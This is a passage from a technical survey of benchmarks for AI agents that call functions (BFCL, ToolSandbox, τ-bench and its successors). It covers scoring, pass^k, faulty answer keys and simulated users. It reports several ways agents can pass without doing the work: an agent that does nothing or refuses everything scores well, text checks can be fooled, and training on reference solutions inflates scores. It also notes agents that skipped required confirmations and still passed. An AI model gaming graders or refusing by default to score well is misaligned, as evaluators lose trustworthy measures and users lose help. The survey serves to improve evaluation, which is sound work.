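The method has several limits. The answering user compares function names and ignores the argument values, so it approves a message to the wrong person if the answer key contains a message to somebody else. The replay shows only the effects that the simulators model. For example, placing an order in BFCL's trading account doesn't reduce the balance. The counts depend heavily on what the annotators consider destructive. Haiku's total ranges from 70 unrequested calls under the first researcher's labels to 201 under the final ones, though the ranking hardly changes. The open models are all small, and the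 $100 budget covered only a full run of Haiku and a partial run of Sonnet.

### Milestones along the way

ToolSandbox scores the path to the result as well as the result. In one of its 1,032 scenarios, the user wants to send a text message while the phone's mobile service is off. Lu and colleagues defined four milestones:

- The phone's settings show that mobile service is on.
- The agent has looked up the recipient with the right arguments, before or after turning on the service.
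- The agent has then called the function that sends a message.
- The phone's message database contains the message, with exactly the right number and roughly the right text.

A program compares each milestone with the conversation at every turn and scores each match from 0 to 1. It then picks the matches that give the highest average while keeping the milestones in the required order. An agent that turns on the service and finds the number but never sends anything gets (1 + 1 + 0 + 0) / 4 = 0.5.

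Lu and colleagues also define minefields, which are events that must not happen. Any match with a minefield reduces the whole score to zero:

$$\text{score} = \text{score}_{\text{milestones}} \times \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if no minefield matches} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

In one scenario the agent needs the current time but has no function to get it. GPT-4 made up a time, used it in a calculation and scored 0.

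If a test checks only the final state, an agent that got partway but never sent the text scores zero, the same as an agent that did nothing, and the developer can't see where it got stuck. Milestones show where, but a score of 0.5 is generous when the recipient got no message. Because milestones give partial credit, GPT-4o's average of 73 in 2024 doesn't mean that it finished 73 percent of the tasks.

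Milestones can also miss damage that nobody thought to list, such as a deleted contact, which a comparison of the entire final state would catch. Lu and colleagues say one obstacle to expanding the test is that milestones must be written by people who know the functions well and are willing to revise them many times. They also leave out scenarios in which the agent must get confirmation before acting.

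Minefields can reward an agent for doing nothing. Mistral 7B often failed to make any calls, and in 2024 it scored 76.8 on the scenarios with a missing function, far above GPT-4o's 42.0, although its overall score was 29.8. Liu and Han's pairs avoid this problem because a model that never acts scores zero on the complete version of each scenario.

### BFCL in late 2026

The current version, V4, dates from July 2025. It added tests of web search, memory management and sensitivity to the required output format, according to Gorilla's *Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)*. V4 still includes the scripted conversations. *TwinCheck* (2026) reports that the official scoring excludes a fifth, composite version of them. Researchers were still using the release of 23 March 2026 that autumn, for CAREFUL-Bench and for *Make Sparse Rewards Count* (2026), a paper on training methods.

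General ability doesn't predict the multi-turn scores well. Averaged over the four versions, Claude Sonnet 5.5 scores 64.9 percent and GPT-5.4 scores 34.0, while the much smaller Llama-xLAM-2-8B scores 70.1. Some of the lost points are due to faults in the test. Liu and Han cite an audit of four function-calling leaderboards, including BFCL, in which the automatic scorers and human reviewers disagreed in 18.5 percent of cases.

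Training on the benchmark itself can raise the score a lot. In *RC-GRPO*, Zhong, Zhai and colleagues (2026) used training material that included BFCL's reference solutions, and raised Qwen2.5-7B's score from 11.25 to 85 percent on multi-turn conversations reserved for validation. Claude Opus 4.5, the best of the commercial models they tested, scored 61.25 percent. BFCL has four versions of each conversation, and the reported percentages fit a validation set with 18, 17, 22 and 23 conversations from the respective versions. Because these numbers are unequal, the split can't have kept all four versions of each conversation together, so the model had probably trained on near-copies of its test conversations.

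## Function calling in a live conversation under a policy

In *τ-bench*, the agent must follow a policy while talking to a customer played by a second language model. This customer can answer the agent's questions, whereas a scripted user would just give the next line of the script. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024) built the test at Sierra, a company that sells customer-service agents to businesses. Tau stands for tool, agent and user.

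### One task from instruction to score

Each task takes place in a simulated business. The shop has 500 customers, 50 products, 1,000 orders and 15 functions, seven of which change data. The agent gets the function descriptions and the policy, but can see the database only by calling functions. The customer model can't see these calls, and it gets a scenario card that the agent never sees. The conversation runs until the customer model ends it or the agent has taken 30 actions, counting both messages and calls.

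In one task the customer is Mei Davis. Her card gives her name and postcode and tells her to return a water bottle and to exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. She has to raise both requests together. If she can only have one, she wants whichever saves more money, but she wants to hear the amount for each. She is also in debt, sad and very brief. A successful run goes roughly like this:

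1. Mei makes both requests. The agent asks who she is and finds her account by name and postcode.
2. The agent reads her order, in which the bottle cost $54.04, and looks up the cheapest pet bed and office chair. Exchanging both would save her $41.64.
3. The policy allows only one return or exchange per delivered order, so the agent tells her that she has to choose and gives her both amounts.
4. Mei chooses the return. The agent asks her to confirm, then calls `return_delivered_order_items` with the order number, the bottle's item number and her credit card.
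5. Mei has no more requests, and the customer model ends the conversation.

A program then calculates the score, which Yao's team calls the reward:

$$r = r_{\text{action}} \times r_{\text{output}}$$

The first factor is 1 if the final database is identical to the answer key's, and 0 otherwise. The second is 1 if the agent's messages contain the strings "54.04" and "41.64", and 0 otherwise. If either check fails, the product is 0. An agent therefore fails if it returns the bottle without working out the saving on the exchange, or if it tells Mei she would save "about $42".

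The agent can look up anything and phrase its messages in any way, but the card must lead to only one correct final database. Mei therefore has to mention both requests together. If she began with the exchange, the agent might carry it out before hearing about the bottle, and the better option would no longer be available. To find cards that still allowed more than one ending, Yao and colleagues ran GPT-4 Turbo more than 40 times on every shop task and inspected those it rarely or never solved. They acknowledge that tuning the cards with one model may have biased the tasks.

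An agent earns no points for asking Mei which option she prefers, but it gets an answer and can still pass, while one that guesses may leave the wrong order in the database.

### Rules that only the agent enforces

The simulated software enforces some of the policy's rules. If the agent tries to charge a card that isn't in the customer's profile, it gets an error message and can correct itself. Other rules exist only in the policy text. The airline's free baggage allowance depends on the passenger's membership tier and cabin class, but the booking function accepts whatever number of paid bags the agent enters. An agent that misreads the allowance gets no warning, and the mistake is found only when the program compares the databases.

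The policy also makes it possible to test refusals. In one airline example, Mia Li wants to switch her flight from Los Angeles to San Francisco. Her ticket is basic economy, which customers can't change but can cancel within 24 hours of booking, and she booked 21 hours ago. The agent should refuse the change and offer to cancel the ticket and book a new one. Agents in BFCL conversations hold back because a function or a value is missing, but this agent has both and must hold back because of a rule.

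Yao's team removed the policy from the agent's input to see how much it mattered. GPT-4o's score fell only from 61.2 to 56.8 percent in the shop, but from 33.2 to 10.8 percent at the airline. The shop's rules are close to common sense, so a good shop score in 2024 was weak evidence that a model could follow a policy. GPT-3.5 dropped only from 10.8 to 9.6 percent at the airline, presumably because it had hardly been following the rules. Anyone who writes a policy-bound test can run the same check, and if removing the policy barely changes the score, the tasks are testing something else.

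The team also read 36 failed GPT-4o conversations from the shop. In 20 of them, the agent made a call with a wrong value or gave the customer wrong or incomplete information. In nine it made a wrong decision, and in seven it completed only part of the request. In one wrong decision, a customer wanted to exchange two items and the agent exchanged the first one immediately, which used up the single exchange the policy allowed. The customer had agreed without knowing the rule, but real customers don't know such rules either, so it is fair to count this against the agent.

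### Succeeding every time

A single success shows that an agent can handle Mei's request, but a shop will get many similar requests and needs the agent to handle nearly all of them. Yao and colleagues therefore introduced pass^k ("pass hat k"), the chance that all of *k* trials of the same task succeed, averaged over the tasks. For a task with *c* successes in *n* trials, the estimate is:

$$\text{pass}^k = \binom{c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

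The denominator is the number of ways to pick *k* trials out of *n*, and the numerator is the number of ways to pick *k* trials that all succeeded. Suppose an agent completes Mei's task in 6 of 8 trials. There are 70 ways to pick four of the eight trials, and all four succeeded in 15 of these, so pass^4 is 15/70, or 0.21.

Raising the measured success rate to the fourth power gives an estimate, here 0.75⁴ or 0.32, that is too high on average. The measured rate is sometimes above the true rate and sometimes below it, and the fourth power magnifies the overestimates more than the underestimates.

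Programmers who test code generators often use a measure with a confusingly similar name, pass@k, which is the chance that at least one of *k* trials succeeds:

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

Mei's eight trials include only two failures, so any four of them include at least one success, and pass@4 is 1. The chance that four trials drawn from the same eight all succeed is only 0.21. Pass@k makes sense when a program can try several solutions and keep the one that works, but Mei has only one conversation, and the agent can't undo a wrong return.

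The drop from pass^1 to pass^4 also shows how an agent's failures are spread across tasks. Suppose two agents each succeed in half of all trials. One that always solves the same half of the tasks has a pass^4 of 0.5, while one with an even chance on every task has a pass^4 of about 0.06.

In 2024, the project's original leaderboard listed the share of airline tasks that GPT-4o solved in every trial as 0.42 for one trial, 0.273 for two, 0.22 for three and 0.20 for four. If it had a 42 percent chance on every task, it would have solved a task four times in a row only about 3 percent of the time. It must therefore have solved some tasks nearly every time and others almost never. A developer can then look for what the failed tasks have in common, which is much easier than tracing intermittent failures.

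Yao's team set the agent's temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its words, to 0 and the customer's to 1, so the differences between trials come mostly from the customer. Pass^k therefore mainly measures whether an agent can handle the same request when it is worded differently.

Some other measures of consistency give credit for repeated failure. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) defines outcome consistency as whether an agent consistently succeeds or consistently fails at a task. On a Princeton leaderboard that reports such a measure, *Consistency on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, one agent with an accuracy of 32.1 percent scores 0.69 for outcome consistency, and another with 80.8 percent scores 0.65. An auditor may want to know that an agent fails predictably, but pass^k is the better guide for a customer because it gives no credit for failures.

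### When the customer has to act

Mei only has to talk, but John Smith, the τ²-bench customer with no phone signal, also has to carry out the repairs. Barres and colleagues therefore gave the customer model in the phone-company tasks 30 functions of its own, 15 to read the state of a simulated phone and 15 to change it. The agent has 13 functions for the company's records and has no access to the phone.

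The team also stopped writing every task by hand. Each fault consists of three kinds of function, shown here for airplane mode:

- An initialisation function creates the fault: `set_airplane_mode(True)`.
- A solution function repairs it: `toggle_airplane_mode()`, which the customer has to run.
- An assertion function tests the result: `assert_service_status("connected")`.

A program builds each task by combining faults, with at most one from each of 15 groups so that no two faults in a task exclude each other. It then runs the initialisations and solutions to check that all assertions hold at the end and that the problem persists until the last repair. This guarantees that the task has a solution and that every repair is necessary. The program also lets the team set the difficulty. It produced 2,285 tasks, from which the team sampled 114 with two to nine faults each. In 2025, the scores of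 GPT-4.1 and o4-mini fell almost to zero on tasks that needed more than seven actions.

A τ²-bench task can use any combination of five checks:

- The final database matches the answer key.
- The agent's messages contain the required information.
- Assertion functions confirm a condition, such as that the phone has service.
- The conversation satisfies a statement in plain language, such as "the agent diagnosed the cause of the issue."
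- Every call in the reference solution appears in the log.

The last check is the strictest, because it fails an agent that reaches the same result in a different way. The phone tasks use only assertion functions, which can miss a needless change to the customer's account if the change doesn't affect the condition they test.

Barres's team ran the phone tasks in three settings to separate failures of reasoning from failures of communication. In the normal setting, the agent had to guide the customer. In the second, there was no customer, and the agent read a ticket with the problem and the criteria for success, then operated the phone itself. In the third, the agent had to guide the customer but received the full list of correct calls for both sides, so it only had to communicate.

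GPT-4.1 scored 34 percent in the normal setting and o4-mini scored 42 percent. When the models guided a customer instead of working alone, GPT-4.1 scored 18 points lower and o4-mini 25 points lower. Both models did better when they had the list of calls, and o4-mini improved more.

Barres and colleagues conclude that communication and coordination are critical bottlenecks, more so than reasoning. Their results show that communication and coordination matter, but give weaker support for ranking them above reasoning. GPT-4.1 failed 66 percent of the tasks with a customer and still failed about 48 percent without one, so most of its failures had nothing to do with the customer. The same is true of o4-mini, though by a smaller margin. The 18- and 25-point differences may also overstate the effect of communication, because the ticket included the criteria for success, which a customer wouldn't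 give the agent. In 6 percent of the phone conversations that the team reviewed, the model playing the customer made a mistake that could prevent success.

The best models now complete almost all of the telecom tasks. LLM Stats' *Tau2 Telecom* lists Claude Opus 4.6 at 99.3 percent and GPT-5.4 at 98.9 percent, compared with about 50 percent for the best models that Barres's team tested in 2025. Scores on the airline tasks are lower. In November 2026, GPT-5.1 led OpenRouter's *τ²-Bench: Airline* with 80.0 percent, but OpenRouter runs the test mainly to compare the companies that host the models, so its list is not a ranking of the newest models.

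### τ³-bench: a policy to search for, and a phone line

τ³-bench came out in March 2026. According to Sierra's announcement, it corrects many of the older tasks and has two new parts, one for searching company documents and one for live voice.

In the document part, the agent works for a bank and no longer sees the whole policy at once. *τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026) spreads the bank's rules and product details over 698 documents. The average task requires about 19 documents and between nine and ten function calls. The agent starts with 14 functions, and another 51 appear only in the documents, so it has to find them before it can use them.

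In one task, a customer who has lost a wallet asks the agent to freeze a card, but the bank's rules and the recent transactions require the agent to cancel it. The customer model follows conditional instructions at important moments. For example, if the agent freezes all three debit cards, the customer says that one has turned up in a jacket pocket.

In March 2026, the best result was 25.5 percent, by GPT-5.2 using command-line searches. Shi and colleagues also ran the test with exactly the right documents in the agent's input, which separates finding the rules from applying them. Claude Opus 4.5 scored highest in this setting, rising from 24.7 to 39.7 percent, so better search alone would not have solved most of the tasks. With no documents, the models averaged about 2 percent.

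Shi's team had language models describe the failures and sort them into groups. The most common problem they highlight, at about 23 percent of failures, was inefficient searching and unfounded assumptions. In one task, the customer asks which account has the highest referral bonus, and many agents assumed without asking that this meant credit cards. About 5 percent of failures came from doing things in the wrong order. The bank automatically rejects requests for a higher credit limit while a dispute is open, but many agents handled the customer's two requests in the order they were made, filing the dispute first. In another 4 percent, the agent trusted the customer too much, for instance by paying out credits because the customer claimed the bank had approved all disputes.

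In May, Sierra's *τ-knowledge* reported that GPT-5.5 had reached 37.4 percent, with a pass^4 of 20.6 percent, and described the pass^4 as more than double the 9.3 percent at launch. The 9.3 percent came from the set-up with the best single-trial score, but another search method had already given GPT-5.2 a pass^4 of 13.4 percent. The fairer comparison is therefore 20 of the 97 tasks against 13. Some of the gain may also come from a change in the test, because each model in the later runs could choose among three search methods.

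The highest scores on Artificial Analysis' *τ³-Banking Benchmark* are now 51.3 percent for Qwen3.8 Max, 50.7 for Grok 4.6 and 50.5 for Muse Spark 1.3. These differences are too small to rank the three, since each of the 97 tasks is worth about a point. Artificial Analysis (2026) moved to a newer version of the tasks in August, so its scores aren't exactly comparable with Sierra's. Testers also have to report the search method, because the version maintained by UK AISI, the British government's AI security institute, gives the agent only a simple text search by default.

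*τ-Voice* (Ray, Dhandhania and colleagues, 2026) turns 278 of the older shop, airline and phone tasks into voice calls. A language model writes the customer's lines, and a speech synthesiser reads them aloud in various accents. The test adds street noise, coughs and the sound quality of a phone line. Both sides can speak at once because the program exchanges audio in slices of 200 milliseconds. The customer can interrupt the agent or just say "mm-hmm" while it is talking, and the agent has to tell the two apart.

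Misheard names are a typical cause of failure, because an agent can't do anything else until it finds the customer's account. In the March paper, voice agents completed 31 to 51 percent of the tasks with clean audio and 26 to 38 percent with realistic audio. GPT-5 completed 85 percent by text. Sierra's *τ-voice* reports that by April, a voice model from xAI that reasons before it answers had reached 67 percent.

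The voice and text evaluations use the same database check, but not the same check on whether the agent gave the required information. A text agent has to write "54.04", but a voice agent may say "fifty-four dollars and four cents", so Ray and colleagues use a language model to judge the voice agent's answer. Sierra presents the voice and text scores as directly comparable because the evaluator is identical, which doesn't quite match the paper.

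### What a pass leaves out

The format is otherwise strongest at testing refusals, but the database comparison often can't distinguish an agent that correctly refuses a request from one that does nothing. When the policy forbids what the customer wants, the correct final database is often unchanged. *Veritas* (2026) counts 24 airline tasks in τ²-bench whose reference solution changes nothing, so an agent that does nothing passes them.

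An agent that turned down every request would score about 48 percent on the airline's 50 tasks, more than GPT-4o scored on the original version in 2024. Its pass^4 would be the same, because it would refuse every time. Evaluators can guard against this by pairing each forbidden request with a nearly identical one that the policy allows, much as Liu and Han did with missing information. For example, Mia Li's basic economy ticket could be paired with one in a fare class that permits changes.

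A pass also doesn't show that the agent followed the required procedure. Yao and colleagues acknowledged that an agent could skip the policy's required step of asking Mei to confirm before returning her bottle, and still pass. *Willful Disobedience* (2026) examined 58 τ² conversations in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet had received full marks, and found at least one such violation in 48.

That share sounds worse than it probably is. In the study's full set of Claude conversations, 449 of the 723 violations were cases of messaging the customer and making a function call in the same turn, which the rules forbid but a customer would hardly notice. In 11 other cases, the agent did arithmetic without the calculator function it should have used, which is riskier because the next result might be wrong. A count that weights both kinds equally doesn't tell a business much, so a tester should decide beforehand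 which rules matter and check those separately.

Some newer tests add a second check where comparing database records is not enough. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) describes a set of 507 business tasks, including returns, hotel bookings and insurance claims. A program compares the final records in every task. In 30 of them (about 6 percent), the agent's last reply to the customer must also meet a yes-or-no requirement written in plain language.

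The reward also doesn't reflect the customer's time. With command-line search, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 scored within a point of each other on the banking tasks, but GPT-5.2 took roughly nine times as long. Shi and colleagues recommend measuring time, calls and backtracking alongside success. The measured times depend on how fast each company's servers were running, so another tester might find a very different gap.

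## Faulty tasks and wrong answer keys

State checks rely on answer keys, and some keys contain mistakes. Princeton's *τ-bench (airline, original)* lists 24 of the 50 airline tasks as having known faults in their grading or specification. An agent may fail such a task without doing anything wrong, or pass it by making the same mistake as the person who wrote the key.

### How a task goes wrong

A common fault is an instruction that lacks necessary detail. In *SABER*, Cuadron, Yu and colleagues at Amazon (2025) reviewed every task in τ-bench and found this fault in 31 of the 50 airline instructions and 53 of the 115 shop instructions. One instruction tells the simulated customer to pay with "the credit card", but the customer has two on file and the answer key accepts only one. If the simulated customer picks one at random, a perfect agent passes only half the time, so the faulty instruction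 makes the agent look unreliable.

Other tasks contain a constraint that no agent can meet. Some airline tasks refer to dates that have already passed. *J-tau* (Yano, Hirako and colleagues, 2026), a Japanese version of the benchmark, found two shop tasks whose key requires an exchange that the shop's database rules out. τ-bench also makes some requests impossible on purpose, such as changing a basic economy ticket, but for those the key expects a refusal.

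A key can also accept only one of several valid outcomes. In one airline task, the original key required a booking without checked bags, although the customer could have three bags for free. A booking with the free bags also follows the policy and costs the same, so Cuadron and colleagues changed the key to accept either.

Some answer keys are wrong. When a flight is delayed, the airline's policy lets the agent issue a compensation certificate only after changing or cancelling the booking. In one task, the customer wanted to do neither, yet the key required a $150 certificate, so an agent could pass only by breaking the policy.

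When the answer key conflicts with the policy, it isn't always obvious which is wrong. Cuadron's team found a shop task whose answer key called for exchanging an item for an identical one. They read the policy as forbidding this and changed the key to a different item. Yano's team found three tasks that required the agent to refuse such an exchange, saw no such rule in the policy, and changed the tasks to allow it. A customer whose lamp arrived broken may well want the same lamp again, so the safest fix is to state the rule in the policy.

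The simulated software can be faulty even when the card and key are right. *Do Agent Benchmarks Do What They Say?* (2026) compares what 34 data-changing functions in four benchmarks are supposed to do with what they actually do, and reports seven defects. In τ²-bench's phone company, the agent can add data to a suspended line, and the checker rewards this. Many reference solutions call the function that adds data, but none triggers either of the two defects found in τ²-bench, so the practical effect is probably small. The problem is worse in a clinical benchmark, where the software returns a success message for each change to a patient's record, although by design it changes nothing, and the grader accepts that message as evidence.

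### The July 2026 audit

The 18.5 percent disagreement rate that Liu and Han cite comes from Vaghasiya, Bhat and colleagues, in *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (July 2026). They ran one model on each of four benchmarks and had three experts compare the official verdicts with what had happened in 496 runs. Besides BFCL and τ²-bench, they covered LiveMCPBench and MCP-Atlas, where agents use large collections of software tools and a language model judges the result. The experts disagreed with 92 verdicts:

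| Benchmark | Who or what gives the verdict | Runs reviewed | Disagreements | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-bench (shop) | Database and text checks | 112 | 11 | 9.8% |
| MCP-Atlas | Language model | 89 | 12 | 13.5% |
| BFCL V4 | Text and state checks | 200 | 40 | 20.0% |
| LiveMCPBench | Language model | 95 | 29 | 30.5% |

These rates are rough. The review took 89 hours of work, or just under 11 minutes per run. If all three experts read every run, each spent less than four minutes on it, which is quick for a long conversation in which the agent must follow a policy. The rates also depend on the agents. Kimi-K2.6 did the τ²-bench tasks and MiniMax-M2.7 did the rest, and a different model would have run into different faults.

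The audit separates false failures from false passes only for τ²-bench, where it found eight false failures and three false passes. Correcting all of them would raise the model's score by five tasks, or about 4.5 points. The errors partly cancel out in the total, but a developer who studies individual failures would still waste time on eight conversations that went well.

In one of the false failures, a customer asks the agent to cancel two flight reservations and wants to know the total cost of the other upcoming flights. Two reservations remain, one for $402 and one for $306. The agent gives the correct answer:

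$$402 + 306 = 708$$

The answer key requires the string "1628", a total that includes the reservations the customer asked to cancel. The agent makes all five expected function calls and leaves the database in the correct state, but it fails because its messages never contain "1628". An agent that forgot to subtract the cancelled flights could pass.

The audit lists this task under the shop, but it involves flights and so belongs under the airline. Yano and colleagues independently found the same mistake in airline task 7 and corrected the total to $708.

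In one example of a false pass, a customer wants to return two orders, and the agent hands the conversation to a human colleague without calling the return function. The agent passes because the answer key specifies an unchanged database. Vaghasiya's team counts this as a failure to help but doesn't say whether the policy allowed the return, and if it didn't, the answer key may be right.

For BFCL, the team examined 50 of the longer conversations. The checker marked 25 of them as failures, 20 because the data didn't match the reference. In some of these 20, the agent had left out an action the user wanted. In others, the data differed in punctuation or in a field unrelated to the request, which is enough to fail because the checker compares all the public data after every turn.

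LiveMCPBench's verdicts are often wrong, and its scores are also unstable. The team ran the same model on the same 95 tasks 23 times, and the scores averaged 69.4 percent but ranged from 57.9 to 76.8, a difference of 18 tasks. In each run, a language model writes new criteria from the text of each task, and a language model then judges the agent against them. People wrote reference steps for the tasks, but the scorer uses them only if it fails to produce criteria. The agent also redid the tasks in each run, so the results don't separate the judge's variation from the agent's.

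If every task were an independent draw with a 69 percent chance of success, scores from 23 runs would typically span about 18 percentage points, almost exactly the range the team saw. Scores on a stable test should vary less, because an agent would always pass the easy tasks and always fail the hardest ones. Comparisons between two models on LiveMCPBench should therefore average several runs of each.

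Vaghasiya and colleagues also offer their own benchmark, Tool-Veritas, which gives them an interest in finding faults in the others. Tool-Veritas uses a program to check the resulting data and a language model only to judge matters such as how well the agent communicated. Its verdicts matched those of the experts in 401 of 420 cases (95.5 percent), and in all 19 others it failed an agent that the experts had passed. As the team acknowledges, these results come from different tasks and models than the audit's, so they support the checker's design but don't allow a fair comparison between benchmarks.

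Faulty tasks also occur outside tests of function calling. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026) describes a program that examined 168 benchmarks in nine fields and found critical problems in more than a quarter of the tasks.

### Repairing the τ benchmarks

Cuadron and colleagues estimated that faults capped the achievable score at about 70 percent for the airline and 92 percent for the shop. They corrected the keys, added missing details to the instructions and released the result as τ-Bench Verified. Averaged over three runs, the scores (in percent) changed as follows:

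| Model | Airline, original | Airline, corrected | Shop, original | Shop, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 45.3 | 78.9 | 77.1 | 81.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 51.3 | 72.1 | 73.3 | 82.3 |
| Qwen3-Thinking-235B | 49.3 | 58.5 | 64.3 | 66.9 |

Of the three models, GPT-5 scored lowest on the original airline tasks and highest on the corrected ones. Some of the gains may come from the corrected instructions being easier as well as clearer, but that can't easily explain why one model gained 34 points and another 9.

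The faults also exaggerated the benefit of an add-on that Cuadron's team had developed. The add-on reminds the agent of the rules and asks the customer to confirm before each call that changes data. It raised GPT-5's score by 17 points on the original airline tasks but by only 3 on the corrected ones.

Princeton's *τ-bench (airline, clean)* removes the faulty tasks and keeps the other 26. This takes less work than repairing them and avoids arguments about how to do it. But each remaining task accounts for nearly four percentage points of the score, and the removed ones may have tested rules that no other task covers.

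*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) gives a more general checklist based on two conditions. An agent should be able to complete a task if and only if it has the ability the task tests, and the checker should pass an agent if and only if it has completed the task. Of the ten benchmarks assessed, seven violated the first condition and seven the second.

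For a state check, they recommend that the key include every final state a successful agent could produce. The comparison should also cover data the agent had no reason to touch, and the required change should be complex enough that an agent can't make it by accident. For a text check like τ-bench's, they recommend testing what happens when the agent uses the word "not" or lists every possible answer. If Mei Davis's agent wrote "I can't refund the $54.04", the message would still contain the required string.

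On τ-bench, Zhu's team also tried an agent that did nothing, and it passed 38 percent of the airline tasks. An agent that printed the entire database would pass a further 2 percent of the airline tasks and 3.6 percent of the shop tasks. Correcting an answer key can even help the agent that does nothing. In the corrected version of the task with the $150 certificate, the database should end up unchanged, which is how that agent leaves it.

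For τ³-bench, Barres and colleagues adopted fixes from Amazon's audit and from outside contributors, including Anthropic. But people keep finding errors. While translating τ-bench for *J-tau*, Yano and colleagues found that 18 tasks, about a tenth of the total, were faulty (six for the airline and 12 for the shop). In one, the customer wants a flight of at most three hours including stopovers, but the flight in the answer key takes seven and a half. In another, the key has the wrong price for a garden hose.

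GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 27.8 to 77.8 percent on the six repaired airline tasks and fell from 95.1 to 85.4 percent on the tasks that were not repaired. The repaired version was in Japanese and the original in English, which probably lowered both new scores, but the repairs more than made up for this on the six tasks. The size of the gain is uncertain because there were only six repaired tasks, with three trials each.

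Translation can also create faults. A shop assistant can often work out an American customer's name from the email address, but nobody can tell from an address in Latin letters which Japanese characters the customer's name uses. Yano's team therefore had to add the name to many of the cards. They also tried machine translation alone, without such corrections. On the shop tasks in this version, with GLM-5.2 as the agent, a language model judged the test itself to be at fault in 54 of 342 trials, failed or successful, compared with 4 in *J-tau*.

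### A score that left out the failures

*J-tau* also corrects an error in how τ-bench calculates its results. If a model returned an empty response or a function call in invalid JSON, the program treated this as a server error. It retried up to three times and, if the problem persisted, excluded the trial. But some models produce such output because they can't handle the task.

Suppose an agent succeeds in 6 of 20 trials, fails one in the ordinary way and returns nothing usable in the other 13. Its success rate is 30 percent, but it rises to 86 percent (6 of 7) if the program drops the 13 unusable trials.

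Qwen3.5-4B, a very small model, returned empty responses in 75 of its 150 airline trials and still scored 93.3 percent, the highest airline score of the 11 models that Yano's team compared. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 85.3. When the team counted unusable trials as failures, the small model scored 28.7 percent, the lowest of all. The strong models' scores changed by only a few points, sometimes upwards, because the team reran the trials.

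An evaluator should always report how many trials the program excluded and why. Yano's rule is a sensible default. It counts an error by the agent as a failure and excludes any trial in which the simulated user makes an error.

### Checking a scenario before use

Reviewing tasks before release takes time, but it uncovers many errors. For *τ-Emotion-Bench*, Singh, Saeidi and colleagues (2026) used language models to generate 580 tasks for ten simulated services, such as a bank, a cinema and a school, and gave the simulated customers emotions such as annoyance or anxiety. A program replayed each reference solution, and a language model decided the unclear cases. The researchers then read all 580 tasks themselves and found that 101, about one in six, needed correction.

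A review of the task in which Nadia Brandt makes a dental appointment begins with people **solving the task by hand**. One colleague plays Nadia from the scenario card, and another plays the agent with only the policy and the functions. For *OSWorld 2.0*, a test of agents that operate a computer, two people independently completed every task (*OSWorld 2.0*, 2026) and checked whether the scoring captured the intended result. In Nadia's case, this would quickly reveal a mismatch if the card gave her year of birth as 1988 and the patient file gave 1989. No agent could then identify her, so every agent would fail the test through no fault of its own.

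The evaluator then **replays the reference** on a fresh copy of the calendar. A program looks up Nadia's appointment, moves it to Thursday at 16:30 and runs the state check, which must pass. The same check must fail on three other calendars: one where nothing has changed, one with Nadia on Wednesday at 11:00, and one where she is on Thursday but another patient has lost an appointment. Someone must also compare every step of the reference with the policy, because software can carry out a wrong solution. The key with the $150 certificate, for example, would have passed a replay.

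The evaluator next looks for **a second valid solution**. The earlier key for this task failed an agent that cancelled Nadia's old record and made a new one. There may be other valid solutions, such as adding the note "works until 15:00" to her file, that a comparison of the entire database would reject. Task writers tend to see only the solution they had in mind, so it helps to run several different models and read their failed conversations. The *OSWorld 2.0* team does this after its human review and finds solutions that the writers had not expected. An evaluator who wants only one solution to count has to state that in the card or the policy.

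Finally, the evaluator should **review every task that all models fail**. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) gives useful questions for reading such a conversation:

- Does the key contradict the policy?
- Does the key rely on data that differ from what the functions returned to the agent?
- Does the customer's request have more than one reasonable meaning, of which the key accepts only one?

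The study gave GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 these questions along with the conversation, the policy and the answer key. A language model can do a first review this way, but a person should confirm any faults it flags before anyone changes a key.

A task that every model fails may still be sound. Singh and Saeidi's team had a person attempt some of the tasks that all their models had failed in every trial, and the person completed them. In other cases the task is faulty. The maintainers of Terminal-Bench (2026), a test of work on the command line, changed 28 tasks, and afterwards each task in the set was solvable by at least one model. One of the faulty tasks had asked for a query in one database language but tested for another.

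If an evaluator reads only the failures, nearly every repair raises the scores and the false passes stay in the test. Yano's team looked for faults mainly among tasks that GLM-5.2 failed at least twice in three attempts, so they could easily have missed a wrong key that the model happened to satisfy. The evaluator should also read some of the passes, starting with tasks that weak models pass and strong ones fail, and run an agent that does nothing. That agent must fail Nadia's task, since her appointment would still be on Tuesday at 10:00.

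## Who plays the user: people and language models

Even when a scenario's card and answer key are sound, the choice of who plays the customer can change the score a lot. In *UserProxyBench*, Jain and Sandhu (2026) ran one agent, built on GPT-5.5, through 375 tasks from the τ benchmarks with each of seven language models as the customer. The agent's average success rate was 64.4 percent when GPT-5.4-mini played the customer and 79.6 percent when Gemini 3.5 Flash did. Someone comparing two agents tested with different simulators could easily mistake a gap like that for a difference between the agents.

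### How a player works from the card

Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, told participants to respond as the customer on the card, pursue every request on it and make nothing up. Participants could say they were unsure and ask the agent to look something up, and were otherwise to talk as they normally would. People follow such instructions imperfectly, and someone playing Nadia Brandt may skim the card, forget the working hours and accept Wednesday at 11:00.

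A language model gets the card, a set of rules and the conversation so far as text, and writes the customer's next message. The whole card is in its input at every turn, so it is less likely to forget a detail. But it tends to write like the assistant its developer trained it to be. In *SimulatorArena*, Dou, Galley and colleagues (2025) found that GPT-4o, playing a person seeking help with a maths problem, wrote about 90 words per message, while real people wrote about 16.

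The model also doesn't need what it asks for, such as a visit to the dentist. τ-bench's simulated customer ends the conversation only when it has achieved the goal on its card, so, as *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (2026) points out, it can't decide that the goal isn't worth the trouble. A card can say when to give up, as Nadia's does, but real customers also give up for reasons that the card's writer didn't foresee.

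Before language models, most simulators followed hand-written rules, and many worked through an agenda, as Hathidara, Yu and colleagues recount in *MIRRORBENCH* (2026). Schatzmann, Thomson and colleagues published the best-known version in 2007. The program starts from a goal with two parts, the constraints on what the customer wants and the facts the customer needs to find out. It turns the goal into a stack of things to say. For Nadia, the stack might be, from top to bottom:

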